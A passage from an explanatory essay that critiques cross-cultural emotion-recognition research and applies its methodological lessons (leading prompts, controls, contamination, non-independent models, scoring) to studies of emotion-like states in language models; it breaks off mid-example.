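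The Himba usually began by naming an action, such as screaming, rather than a feeling. When they named an action, the experimenter asked, "Can you think of a single word to describe the feeling, the emotion?" After prompts like this, the Himba mentioned some mental state on 71% of trials, compared with 83% for the Americans. So even this relatively open task led people to talk about emotions, and the Himba still didn't give the expected ones.

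Gendron's team then gave 37 other Himba the two-sound task. On some trials the wrong sound matched the right one in valence, arousal or both. The Himba did better than chance only when the sounds had the same arousal but different valence, such as a growl and a cry of triumph. On those trials they were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that people everywhere may hear whether a voice sounds pleasant or unpleasant, but not which emotion it expresses.

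The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this second experiment. When the two sounds differed in both valence and arousal, as with a growl and a sigh of relief, the Himba did no better than chance. Those trials should have been the easiest, so the Himba may have had trouble with the task itself. If so, their failure to tell anger from fear isn't good evidence that they can't.

Sauter and her co-authors made much the same point in a 2015 reply. They reanalysed their data and found that the Himba had chosen correctly whether or not the two sounds differed in valence. They also thought that Gendron's team had obscured the result by including triumph, pleasure and relief, and had not properly checked that people understood the stories. In the 2010 study, participants could replay a story until they could explain the intended emotion in their own words, and the trials began only when the experimenter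 was satisfied with the explanation.

Gendron's team answered the first criticism by dropping the positive emotions, which left the pattern unchanged. They answered the second by arguing that the check had taught people the Western emotion concepts, and that a concept is probably not very universal if the Himba have to learn it before they can pass the test. The team had asked its own participants only whether they understood the story, so a participant could understand it in a Himba way.

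Both teams had reason to check that participants understood the story, since a wrong answer may otherwise only mean that someone misheard it. But when the check asks about the emotion, anyone who interprets the story differently must either adopt the researcher's interpretation or drop out. It is harder to see how the check could have taught participants which *sound* goes with fear, since they completed it before they heard any sounds.

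The order of the trials may matter more. Sauter's team gave all the trials for one emotion together, while Gendron's team mixed the emotions. The studies differed in at least two ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Separating the two would take a study with four groups, one for each combination of check or no check and grouped or mixed trials.

Some retellings of the dispute are also inaccurate. Barrett writes in *Additional aspects of the Sauter et. al (2010) experiment* that the original paper did not report the check, but that paper did say that participants "were asked how the person was feeling". The details about replaying the stories appeared only in 2015.

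### Made-up sounds for unfamiliar emotions

Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues, including Barrett and Gendron, tested whether Sauter's 2010 procedure could make almost any emotion look universal (*Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, 2018). They chose six emotions that have no single word in English, invented a type of sound for each, and had people from the United States and Namibia perform the sounds. They then used the procedure, including the check and the blocked trials, with 55 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 34 Chinese students and 42 Americans.

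| Emotion | Story | Hadza above chance? | Chinese above chance? | Americans above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigil | Someone sees a chubby baby and wants to squeeze it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Itoshii | Someone thinks fondly of a loved one who has moved away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liget | Someone works hard towards a goal and feels a rush of energy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Glückschmerz | Someone is upset that a bad person had good luck | Not quite | Yes | Yes |
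| Lajja | Someone makes a small mistake and feels bad but playful | Not quite | No usable data | Yes |
| Greng jai | Someone turns down help because it would be a trouble to others | No | Yes | Yes |

Barrett's web page says that the Hadza succeeded with five of the six, but that count includes two that narrowly missed significance. The Hadza's scores were also low. They chose the expected sound 58% of the time for liget, which counted as a success, and 57% and 58% of the time for the two near misses.

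Part of the explanation may be that blocked trials give away the answer to anyone who notices repetition. Suppose a listener doesn't understand gigil or the story but can tell the six types of sound apart and remember them. In the first trial, the listener guesses. In the second, a gigil sound returns, and four times out of five the wrong sound is of a new type, so only the gigil sound is familiar. A listener who always chooses the type that keeps coming back can expect to score 50%, 90%, 98% and then almost 100% twice, an average of about 88%, without any feedback. Although the design allowed this strategy, the Hadza scored far below 88%, so they can't have made much use of it.

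The researchers also used the check to exclude participants. For lajja, they kept only those who described the feeling as pleasant, as people do in the Indian culture the word comes from. None of the Chinese participants did, which left only 12 Hadza and 10 Americans in the analysis. The resulting score therefore covers only people who already agreed with the researchers about the story.

Defenders of universality can reasonably object that the researchers designed the sounds to suit their own understanding of the emotions, so a listener with a similar understanding might match a sound to its story without help from the procedure. The researchers answer that people who labelled the sounds freely, before the main task, showed little agreement. A more direct test would shuffle the sounds so that, for example, the one made for gigil goes with the story about turning down help. If people still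 chose the assigned sound more often than chance, the procedure would have to be responsible.

The team did not test the emotion words, the check and the blocked trials separately, partly because so few Hadza were available. The study therefore doesn't prove that anyone coached the Himba, but it does show that scoring above chance on this procedure is poor evidence for universality, because participants can also score above chance on emotions that nobody considers universal.

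### Hints in a prompt

A hint anywhere in a model's context can affect its answer, even in text a researcher may not consider part of the instructions.

| Where the hint is | Example | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | "You are a warm companion with deep feelings." | Instructions about the answer format only |
| Worked examples | Three sample answers, all of them "sad" | No examples, or examples from an unrelated task |
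| Earlier turns | The user has already said that the model seems upset | A new conversation |
| Persona | "Imagine you are the person in the story." | No role, or a question about the character by name |
| Named emotion | "How anxious are you?" | "Describe your current state, if you have one." |
| Leading question | "Why did that story upset you?" | "Did anything change after the story? If so, what?" |
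| Opening words of the answer | The software starts the reply with "I feel" | No opening words |

Whether these are errors depends on the claim being tested. Asking a model to imagine being someone in a story is a fair way to test whether it knows what people feel in that situation, but a bad way to find out about the model's own state, because the model has been told to describe someone else's.

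Anthropic used two question formats in an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. In the first, the model had to choose between two of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables. The software began the answer with an opening bracket and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the model could not answer that it had no preference. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. They then rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. A model could produce these ratings because it has preferences of its own or because it only knows what a good assistant is supposed to prefer.

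The second format was "How would you feel about" followed by an activity. The researchers ignored the reply and measured the emotion vectors while the model processed the name of the activity. By then, the words "how would you feel" may already have activated emotion concepts. Because these words were the same every time, they can't explain why one activity activated "blissful" more than another, but they could have raised all the readings. The same activities after "How long would it take to" would make a good comparison.

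The experiment also included a kind of priming that does not appear in the transcript, so a reader who had only the questions and answers would see a stable-looking preference and have no reason to doubt it. When Anthropic added the "blissful" vector while the model was processing an activity's name, the activity's rating rose by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce the same 50% chance to about 15%.

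### Questionnaires after upsetting stories

Two well-known studies tried to put a model into an emotional state and then measured it with a psychological questionnaire. *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang et al., 2023) introduced EmotionBench, a collection of more than 400 situations that tend to cause one of eight negative emotions, such as anger, guilt or jealousy. The model first rated ten words for positive feelings and ten for negative ones, each from 1 to 5. It then read a situation, with the instruction to imagine being the protagonist, and rated the words again. More than 1,200 people did a similar task for comparison.

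The instruction in EmotionBench is the persona hint in the table above. A model that follows it will report what the protagonist would feel, whether or not its own state changes. EmotionBench is therefore a reasonable test of emotion concepts, but its scores are not evidence of an emotion-like state.

The starting scores cause a second problem. Before reading anything, GPT-4 averaged 49.8 out of 50 for positive feelings and 10.0, the minimum, for negative ones. People averaged 28.0 and 13.6. GPT-4's scores were already at or near the limits of both scales, so almost any change had to be in the expected direction. Random answers to the second questionnaire would average 30 on both scales, which would have looked like a strong emotional reaction.

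In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety inventory. It has 20 statements, such as "I feel tense" and "I feel calm", each rated from 1 to 4. Ratings of the calm statements are reversed before scoring. Totals run from 20 to 80, and researchers treat scores of 45 or more as high anxiety in people. GPT-4 answered the inventory without a narrative, after a traumatic narrative, or after a traumatic narrative followed by a relaxation exercise.

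| What came before the inventory | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 |
| A traumatic narrative | 67.8 |
| A traumatic narrative, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

The most effective of the five narratives, about military combat, produced an average of 77.2. Neutral text, including a vacuum cleaner manual, did not have this effect. The researchers wrote of "anxiety" in the model but said they did not mean it literally.

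A model that only continued the text in a fitting way would produce almost the same table. With nothing before the inventory, the most fitting answers are those of a polite assistant, who is mostly calm. After a combat scene, they are those of someone who was there, who would give nearly every statement the most anxious rating. A breathing exercise makes calmer answers more fitting, while a vacuum cleaner manual should make no difference. The score of 77.2 fits this explanation especially well, because it averages 3.9 out of 4 per statement, which one would expect from a soldier under fire but not from someone who had just read about one.

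None of this proves that GPT-4's state did not change. The scores would look much the same either way, so they can't help decide between the two explanations. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, and a newer model might score differently. A low score would be just as hard to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model to say that it has no feelings.

### Training as coaching

Even if a researcher starts a new conversation and removes every hint from the prompt, the model's training can still influence its answers. During post-training, developers may reward or discourage statements about emotion. This resembles the check that the Himba had to pass before their trials began, but it is much longer.

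Anthropic found that post-training changed the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as well as the model's wording, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" less active. One could describe the result as a gloomier model, or as a model that has learned that its character should respond seriously to serious questions. The vectors respond to concepts relevant to the next words, so they would change in either case. The developer may not have intended the change, since the model may fill gaps in its character with human habits from pretraining.

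Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which was obviously false. The claim "I feel nervous" seems more credible mainly because nobody can check it by looking.

Denials have the same problem. If a developer trains a model to say that it is only a program and has no feelings, the answer is evidence about the training. Comparing the model before and after post-training can show how much of its emotional self-description came from that stage. But the comparison can't reveal an opinion the model held before it was coached, because at that point the model has no settled character to report on. A question about its feelings is just the start of a document that any sort of speaker might continue.

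Newer models may also have learned the expected results of these studies from their training data. The inventories are in textbooks, and newspapers reported that traumatic stories make ChatGPT anxious. A model trained on those reports could recognise the experiment and reproduce the reported result. Researchers who study people worry about participants who guess the hypothesis, and a language model may have been trained on the paper that states it. Using new questions and stories that are not online would reduce this problem.

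### Asking a model about its welfare

Some developers interview their models about whether they are suffering or object to how people use them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's testing, included interviews by Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies AI welfare. The model usually said that it was uncertain whether it was conscious, and that its welfare was mostly positive if it had any. Eleos also found it extremely suggestible, because simple changes to the conversation could make it talk as if it had hidden feelings or as if it were a tool without any. Eleos did not treat the answers as proof of anything about the model's experience.

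It is good practice to report a model's suggestibility along with its answers, and interviewers could also measure it. They could open one set of interviews by mentioning that some researchers think models suffer, another by mentioning that some think models have no feelings, and a third with neither remark, then ask the same questions in all three. Suppose the model describes its situation as bad in 60% of the first set, 10% of the second and 25% of the third. Changing the opening remark can then shift the figure by 50 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two versions of the model would mean little unless both had answered under exactly the same conditions. Even if a model gave the same answer in all three sets, it might just have learned that answer in post-training.

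### Neutral scripts and better controls

Much of the Himba dispute came from using one question to check both whether people had followed a story and what emotion they understood from it. To check the first, a researcher can ask what happened in the story. For the one about the loved one who moved away, the question could be "Who left?" This identifies people who misheard, without naming the character's emotion or making them name it. Questions about the emotion can wait until after the main task. The same applies to models, where the emotion questions can also go in a separate conversation. The researcher should report how many respondents failed the check and give the results with and without them.

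In studies that try to change a model's state, the control text needs to resemble the upsetting story. A vacuum cleaner manual has no narrator, plot or people, and any of these differences could explain a difference in scores. A better control for a car crash story would be an equally long and dramatic story about winning a race, told by the same sort of narrator. A second control would tell the crash story from a calm paramedic's viewpoint. If the model's answers follow the narrator's feelings rather than the event, the paramedic version should produce much lower anxiety scores.

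The questionnaire should also include states that the model can't have. This is a discriminant test, which checks that a measure responds to its target and not to things that resemble it. After the crash story, the model would rate "My neck hurts" and "My hands are shaking" along with "I feel tense". If all three ratings rise, the model is probably answering as the narrator. If only the rating for "I feel tense" rises, the result is harder to interpret, because post-training may have taught the model to deny having a body but still let it play an anxious character.

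The researcher could then tell the model that the story is over and ask it to rate itself and the narrator separately. These tests can distinguish the two explanations somewhat better than a single total.

| Test after a frightening story | If the model is continuing the story | If its own state has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety questionnaire | Score rises | Score rises |
| Statements about pain or shaking hands | Ratings rise too | Little change |
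| Separate ratings for narrator and model | Only the narrator's stay high | Both may stay high |
| Unrelated task with no mention of feelings | No lasting effect | Some effect |

The last row matters most because it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. It still needs the matched control story, since any long, dramatic text might affect a later task.

When the answers are free text, the scorers shouldn't know which story the model read before answering. Removing the story from the transcript is not always enough, because the answer may refer to it, so someone other than the scorers should delete such references before the scoring. The same applies when a model does the scoring, because it may rate the combat scene instead of the answer if it sees both.

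Finally, researchers should publish complete transcripts, including the system prompt, the model version, any words the software put at the start of the answer, and any discarded runs. Nobody can now hear what the translators said to the Fore in 1967. With a full transcript, a critic who suspects that one sentence gave away the answer can delete that sentence and rerun the study, as long as the developer still offers the model.

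## Choosing which people, languages and models to test

Neutral instructions remove hints from the procedure, but not what people learned before the study. So Ekman went to the South Fore, and later researchers have also compared Western groups with people who have had as little contact as possible with Western culture. If the two groups still agree, contact is unlikely to be the reason.

Isolation doesn't rule out every kind of learning. Two isolated peoples could each learn from experience that a tearful face goes with loss, because both cry over their dead. Two groups are also a small sample of humanity. *Attentional Bias to Facial Expressions of Different Emotions* compared German children and adolescents with a Namibian hunter-gatherer group of similar age. Both groups paid extra attention to fearful faces but not to angry ones, and the study cautions that two small samples can't establish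 a universal pattern. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because a single society that reads a face differently refutes the claim that everyone reads it the same way.

### Three peoples with little Western contact

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues asked 54 Himba and 68 visitors to a Boston museum to sort 36 photographs of faces into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same thing. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. Half of each group heard the six emotion words in their own language, with regular reminders, while the other half weren't given the words.

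Without the words, the Americans typically separated the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the pouting ones with the nose-wrinkling ones. The Himba also separated the smiling, wide-eyed and most of the neutral faces, but mixed up the scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling ones. Americans who heard the words sorted the faces into the six expected categories, but the words changed the Himba's piles only slightly. The researchers asked the people who had sorted without the words what was in their piles. The Americans used an average of 4.5 of the emotion words and the Himba 0.8. The Himba more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something.

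The study also scored how often a photograph ended up in a pile made up mostly of its own emotion. The Himba scored 49.6% and the Americans 67.1%. The difference is probably real, but neither figure means much alone, because Gendron and colleagues had no estimate of what random sorting would score. A photograph in a pile by itself also counted as consistent, so someone who made 36 piles of one would have scored 100%. Shuffling the photographs among each person's piles and rescoring them would give a baseline. The Himba's tidy pile of wide-eyed faces isn't clear evidence that they saw fear, because the set had no surprised faces and the fearful ones were higher in arousal than the rest.

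*The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports a study done in the local language in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The researchers showed six photographs of faces to 36 adolescents and asked them to point to the person who felt a named emotion. Participants could also say that the face wasn't there or that they didn't know. All of them chose the smiling face for happiness. For sadness, 53% chose the predicted face, compared with 39% for fear, 22% for disgust and 6% for anger. For anger, 56% chose the gasping face, with its wide eyes and open mouth, which Western viewers usually call afraid. The researchers asked another 36 adolescents about intentions instead of emotions, and 69% of them chose the gasping face for threat.

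Nobody had predicted this, so the team ran a second study with new participants and a single question. They asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four people was about to attack someone. Of the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowling one. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowling face, at 47%. This is strong evidence, because testing new participants reduces the risk of relying on a chance result, and with only one question nobody could use elimination across trials. The result still fails both of Ekman's standards for a counterexample, but only because fewer than half of the Spaniards chose the same face.

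*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) tested Hadza who still got most of their food by hunting and gathering. In the first study, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans said in their own words what the person in each of six photographs was feeling. The Hadza's answers matched the predicted emotion 24% of the time, and the Americans' answers 73% of the time. About two thirds of the Hadza called the scowling face angry, but many used the same word for the pouting and gasping faces. None of the Hadza called the wrinkled-nose face disgusted.

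Some of the gap depends on whether describing an action counts as naming an emotion. Of the Hadza, 58% said that the smiling person was laughing or smiling, and 42% said that the pouting person was crying. The researchers counted neither answer. If they had counted both, the Hadza average would have been at most about 40% instead of 24%, but still far below the Americans' score. The researchers had a reason to be strict, since people cry for many reasons, and some Hadza also said that the person with the wrinkled nose was crying.

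In the second study, participants heard a short story that named an emotion and chose between two faces. Ekman had used a similar task with the Fore, but the researchers here controlled how the other face differed from the predicted one. The table gives the estimated chance of choosing the predicted face, where guessing would give 50%.

| How the two faces differed | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
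| In valence and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| In valence only | 77% | 87% |
| In arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| In neither | 64% | 87% |

The Hadza did much better when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. When the faces differed in neither valence nor arousal, they scored 64%, which is what someone would get by knowing 28% of the answers and guessing the rest. The Americans scored 87%, equivalent to knowing 74%.

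On those hardest pairs, the Hadza chose the predicted face 72% of the time for fear, 61% for anger and 59% for disgust. Among people with no schooling and little Swahili, the estimates were 65%, 58% and 60%, and only the one for fear was significantly above chance. Each year of school multiplied the odds of matching the gasping face to fear by about 1.3. School didn't help with anger or disgust, as it should have if it simply made people better at tests. It seems more likely that some Hadza learned the link between the gasping face and fear from outsiders, which is what researchers try to avoid by studying an isolated people.

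### Early and later studies compared

According to Gendron and colleagues, only three papers until 2008 reported formal experiments with the six emotions in small-scale societies. The experiments covered four societies, and all used supplied words or stories. Some people may have been counted twice. In 1975, Sorenson published results for the Sadong with the same sample size, averages and pattern of errors as in the 1969 study, but he described a free-response task where the 1969 paper had described a word list. Either one description is wrong or two separate groups gave identical answers. Ekman later indicated that he had not used free response.

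By 2020, researchers had published at least eleven more experiments, in six small-scale societies. Four supported universality, three of them with supplied answers. The rest found substantial variation in what people saw in the faces. The change of task explains a good deal of the difference between the two periods, since Sorenson's free-response studies had already found little support in the 1970s. But it isn't the whole explanation. The Trobriand adolescents chose from supplied faces, as the Fore had, and only 6% of them picked the scowl for anger, compared with more than 80% of Fore adults. (The Trobrianders did have a harder task, with six faces instead of three and a single word instead of a story.)

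The groups studied in both periods were only partly isolated. Gendron and colleagues point out that the Fore lived under colonial rule and had sustained contact with settlers and missionaries, which is hard to reconcile with Ekman's description of people who had met few or no outsiders. The Hadza had met researchers before, though not for studies of emotion.

Most of the studies that found variation came from two teams. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* calls the teams independent, but both were critical of universality and their members have written together. Their agreement is still good evidence but, like the agreement between Ekman and Izard, it is somewhat weaker than agreement between unconnected teams. A study designed jointly by critics and defenders, who specified in advance which results would count against each side, would provide stronger evidence than another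 study by either side alone.

### What defenders reply

Suttie (2017) quotes the psychologist Jessica Tracy, who thinks the number of studies with similar results shows that something about emotional expression is universal. Most of those studies compared people who share films and television, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Her better evidence is that people born blind can produce the display of pride, which they can't have copied by sight. Studying isolated groups was meant to rule out the same kind of copying. But a blind child could still learn the posture from touch or from being told about it.

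Another reply is that translation makes people look less capable than they are. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear words for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, whereas English has hundreds for emotion alone. English has gaps too. Matsumoto and Ekman report that 62.5% of Americans chose the word "contempt" for the contempt face, compared with 77% to 87% of Japanese, Sumatrans, Vietnamese, Poles and Hungarians. We wouldn't conclude from this that Americans know less about contempt, so we shouldn't conclude that the Hadza know less about disgust because they don't have a ready word for it. However, vocabulary can't easily explain the results of the second Hadza study, in which nobody had to produce a word.

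Defenders can also point out that the Hadza scored above chance even when they couldn't use valence or arousal to tell the answers apart. That result fits some versions of the universality thesis, which predict only a shared core with local variations, like the dialects of a language. It doesn't fit the textbook version, in which people everywhere recognise the same six faces. The Hadza were right 64% of the time when guessing would give 50%, which is too low to justify using faces to screen travellers at a border.

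Finally, a difference between two groups may not reflect a deep cultural difference. The Hadza and the Americans also differ in schooling and in experience with tests. People from Western countries posed for all the photographs, which may have put the Hadza at a disadvantage. Gendron and colleagues accept that comparing two cultures can't show which difference mattered.

### Why no ordinary language model is isolated

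Ordinary language models have no equivalent of the South Fore, whom researchers chose for their isolation from Western media. Developers train models on web pages, books and code, and different companies' collections overlap heavily because they draw on the same web. Many developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, they train one model to reproduce another's probabilities, so a habit can spread between models without any person having written it down.

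Shared training text can explain why two models treat fear and anxiety as similar. It can also explain why a model agrees with people, since people wrote most of that text. The close match between Claude's emotion vectors and human ratings of pleasantness therefore isn't evidence that emotions have a natural arrangement that any intelligent system would discover. Evidence for that would have to come from a system that had not learned from human descriptions of emotion.

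### Twelve models that may count as one

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found similar emotion vectors in a dozen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong used 20 emotion words plus "neutral", which make 210 pairs. Like Xing and colleagues, Jeong ranked the pairs by how similar their vectors were and correlated the rankings from different models. Among the post-trained models of five families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Jeong describes this as universality across architectures (network designs).

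The twelve models amount to fewer than twelve independent tests, even leaving aside that they all read the same passages. They form six pairs, each a base model and its post-trained version. In the five families that agreed, the two versions correlate at 0.92 or more, so the second adds little information. Two of those families are Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. Meta said when it released Llama 3.2 that it had made the small models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training them partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, so one would expect the two families to be similar. Jeong instead takes their correlation of 0.92 as a sign that a family keeps its emotion structure at different sizes.

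Some model families from different companies are also linked. Hugging Face chose much of the training text for SmolLM2, another of the five families, using a filter trained on a Llama model's ratings of web pages.

The sixth family, Google's Gemma-3 1B, agreed less. Its post-trained version correlated with the other five at 0.53 to 0.63, and Jeong left it out of the universality claim as less mature. There was a technical reason to exclude it, since its activations pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text, which makes the comparison unreliable. But Jeong also marks a correlation of 0.7 on one chart as the threshold for inclusion. Such a rule would guarantee agreement among the remaining models, just as discarding ambiguous photographs guarantees agreement about the rest.

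If n measurements have an average correlation of r, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent measurements. For twelve models that correlate at 0.8, this effective number is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) = 12 / 9.8, or about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

In this formula, r should include only the correlation that comes from shared sources. Models that had each found the same structure independently would also correlate highly, and their agreement would then be independent evidence for that structure. Nobody knows how much of the 0.8 comes from shared text. If half of it does, r is 0.4 and the twelve models count as 2.2, and if none of it does, they count as twelve. The figure of 1.2 is the worst case, in which all of the correlation comes from shared text, and nothing in the study rules it out.

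Anthropologists have the same difficulty with societies that share a history. They call it Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s.

Jeong lists three possible explanations for the shared structure (the task of predicting text, overlapping training text, and the way human language describes feeling) and acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between them. The result is still useful to engineers, because if several models arrange emotions similarly, a monitoring method that works on one is more likely to work on another, whatever the reason for the similarity.

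### Test items that models have already read

The Fore could not have seen the answers to Ekman's tests beforehand, but a language model's training data may contain the answers to any test on the web, including the standard emotional intelligence tests. Researchers call this contamination, and it is different from learning about emotion in general. Learning from thousands of stories that people grieve for the dead gives a model the kind of knowledge the test is meant to measure, whereas a model that has memorized the answer to a particular question may have learned nothing else about emotion.

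Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions it hasn't seen. If it has memorized the answers to 15 questions on a 40-question test, it will get those right and 15 of the other 25, for a score of 75%. The extra 15 percentage points would not carry over to conversations with real users.

Changing the names in a question is a weak check for memorisation, because the model may still match the plot to the original. Changing a detail that alters the best answer is a better check. The message about the absent brother might continue, "He said he'd be back, and last time he broke my arm because I hadn't." The writer still sets a place at dinner, but the best answer is now fear. A model that has memorised the original item would be more likely to answer sadness.

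Contamination can also distort comparisons between languages. If a test has circulated in English for years and a researcher translates it into Amharic, memorized answers may raise the model's English score but not its Amharic one. The researcher could then mistake the gap for evidence that the model has a poor understanding of Amharic or of Ethiopians.

### English labels in other languages

When Hadza participants used their word *ofa-* for a pouting face, the study scored it as "anger" and counted it as a mismatch. The participants may have been using the word correctly, because it may cover more than "anger" does. Gendron and colleagues consider both this possibility and the possibility that Hadza people express anger with many different faces. A model that had learned the Hadza word perfectly would lose the same points. Jeong's study can't detect such differences either, because all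 its emotion labels and passages were in English. It would also have missed any category that some of the models had but English lacks.

Belay and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *CuLEmo* partly because many emotion datasets in other languages are translations of English ones, with the English labels carried over. The benchmark has 400 questions per language about situations in which the expected emotion depends on culture. The languages are Amharic, Arabic, English, German, Hindi and Spanish. The models' scores varied with the language and the country. They often scored higher when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in the country's own language.

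A question in English about Ethiopians tests what the model has learned about them, probably mostly from English text. Someone in Addis Ababa who writes to a chatbot in Amharic needs a model that understands Amharic, so the lower score in Amharic may be more relevant. A study should report both scores. It should also report how often native speakers agree, because a model can't match all of them when they disagree.

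Small gaps in score between languages deserve little attention, because a score of around 60% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way from chance alone.

### Better samples of people and models

Researchers can reduce each of these problems, but they still won't have a model as isolated as emotion universality researchers hoped the Fore were.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it can't show |
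|---|---|---|
| New items that have never been online | The model isn't repeating stored answers | Where its general knowledge came from |
| Categories from native speakers | Whether the model uses emotion words as those speakers do | Whether other peoples share the categories |
| Models from distinct lineages | The result isn't one developer's quirk | That the models reached it independently |
| Small models trained on controlled text | Whether a structure appears without certain texts | Whether large models acquire it in the same way |

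Learning a people's own emotion categories is slow. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* recommends living in the community for a long time and taking part in its daily life. A researcher who had done that might know whether *ofa-* covers the feeling of someone who pouts. For a widely spoken language, a team can get much of the benefit by paying native speakers to write the situations and the answers. The speakers could also sort their own emotion words into piles, as the Himba sorted faces. Translators can then explain the results in English, but they shouldn't decide which answers are correct.

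Before counting models as separate cases, researchers should find out which model each one was built from, which models' outputs it was trained on and which text collections it shares with others. They can then treat each lineage as one case and its other members as repeats. Developers don't always publish this information, so some models that look unrelated will be related.

Training small models from scratch is the closest equivalent to an expedition to an isolated society. To test Jeong's three explanations, a team could assemble three text collections with no documents in common, one of them in a language other than English. It would train two architectures on each collection, twice each from different random starting points, giving twelve models. If models with the same text but different architectures correlated at 0.9, and models with different text but the same architecture correlated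 at 0.5, the text would matter more than the architecture. If all twelve correlated at 0.9, shared documents couldn't be the reason. But people wrote all three collections, so the result might only mean that different communities write about emotion in similar ways.

The team could also delete every passage that mentions fear from one collection and train a new model on what is left. A control model would lose the same amount of text, chosen at random. If the model trained without the fear passages still separates frightening situations from merely unpleasant ones, it didn't need explicit mentions of fear to do so. A failure would be harder to interpret, because models this small may not form clear emotion categories, as results from Gemma-3 1B suggest. The team should first train a model on the full collection, and delete the passages only if that model can make the distinction.

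## Scoring the answers

Matching scores are percentages, and their value as evidence depends on what researchers compare them with. Psychologists usually compared them with the score expected from guessing, and counted scores clearly above it as evidence for universality. Researchers who test language models often make the same comparison, or compare the model with the average answer of a group of people. Both comparisons can overstate a model's ability.

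### Above chance in every culture

In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled the cross-cultural studies and found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance, but did better with expressions from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those that lived in the same country or telephoned each other more.

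Supporters and critics of universality both expect scores above chance, so such scores can't decide between them. Among the critics, Russell put the amount of universality somewhere above 0%, and Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than would be expected by chance.

A larger study can also make a smaller difference from chance statistically significant. With 1,000 respondents and six words, a score of 19% is significantly above the 16.7% expected from guessing, but nobody would call an expression universal if 81% of people chose a different word for it. A researcher can put 1,000 items to a language model in an afternoon, so a significant result is very weak evidence that the model performs well.

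Nelson and Russell (2013), in *Universality Revisited*, argued that the size of the scores matters more. They pointed out that the usual methods inflate matching scores, and that the scores vary with the emotion, the culture and the language. Scores already varied in the 1969 study, where the Fore group tested in Pidgin scored 17 points higher than the other Fore group on happy faces but 15 points lower on disgust or contempt. The groups were made up of different people, so language may not be the only reason. Barrett's web page *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples* gives an average of about 72% for countries such as Japan, Ethiopia and Turkey. It also reports that in Elfenbein and Ambady's data, people averaged just under 80% on faces from their own culture and 68% on faces from other cultures.

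Ekman replied that universality never required everyone to agree. A photograph can be a poor example of an emotion, a translator can pick the wrong word, and some people will find the task strange. So he counted majorities. In all 21 literate countries he reviewed, most people chose the predicted word for happiness, sadness and disgust. Most did so for surprise in 20 countries, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the six exceptions, the predicted word was still the most common answer. He also cited a free-response study of Canadians, Greeks and Japanese by Russell's own group, in which the most common word was the predicted one in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the fearful face, which the Japanese most often called surprised. Matsumoto and Ekman wrote in 2004 that Ekman had already answered the questions about statistical criteria.

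Counting majorities is a much better test than beating chance. Someone who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would get about a fifth of the angry faces right, well short of a majority. But the count treats 51% and 97% as the same result, so it misses the variation that Nelson and Russell described. Gendron and colleagues explain that even a strong version of the universality thesis allows for some variation, through display rules and "decoding rules" about how to interpret other people's expressions. Unless the researcher says beforehand how much variation would be too much, almost any set of scores would fit the thesis.

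### A respondent who says "surprise" too often

A matching score also rewards people for overusing a word, like the respondent who calls every unpleasant face angry. Psychologists call a matching score for one emotion a hit rate, and Wagner (1993), in *On measuring performance in category judgment studies of nonverbal behavior*, proposed a correction called the unbiased hit rate:

unbiased hit rate = hits² ÷ (times the emotion was shown × times the respondent gave that answer)

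Suppose a model sees 100 surprised faces and 100 fearful ones, and must call each face one or the other.

| | Model says "surprise" | Model says "fear" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 surprised faces | 95 | 5 |
| 100 fearful faces | 70 | 30 |

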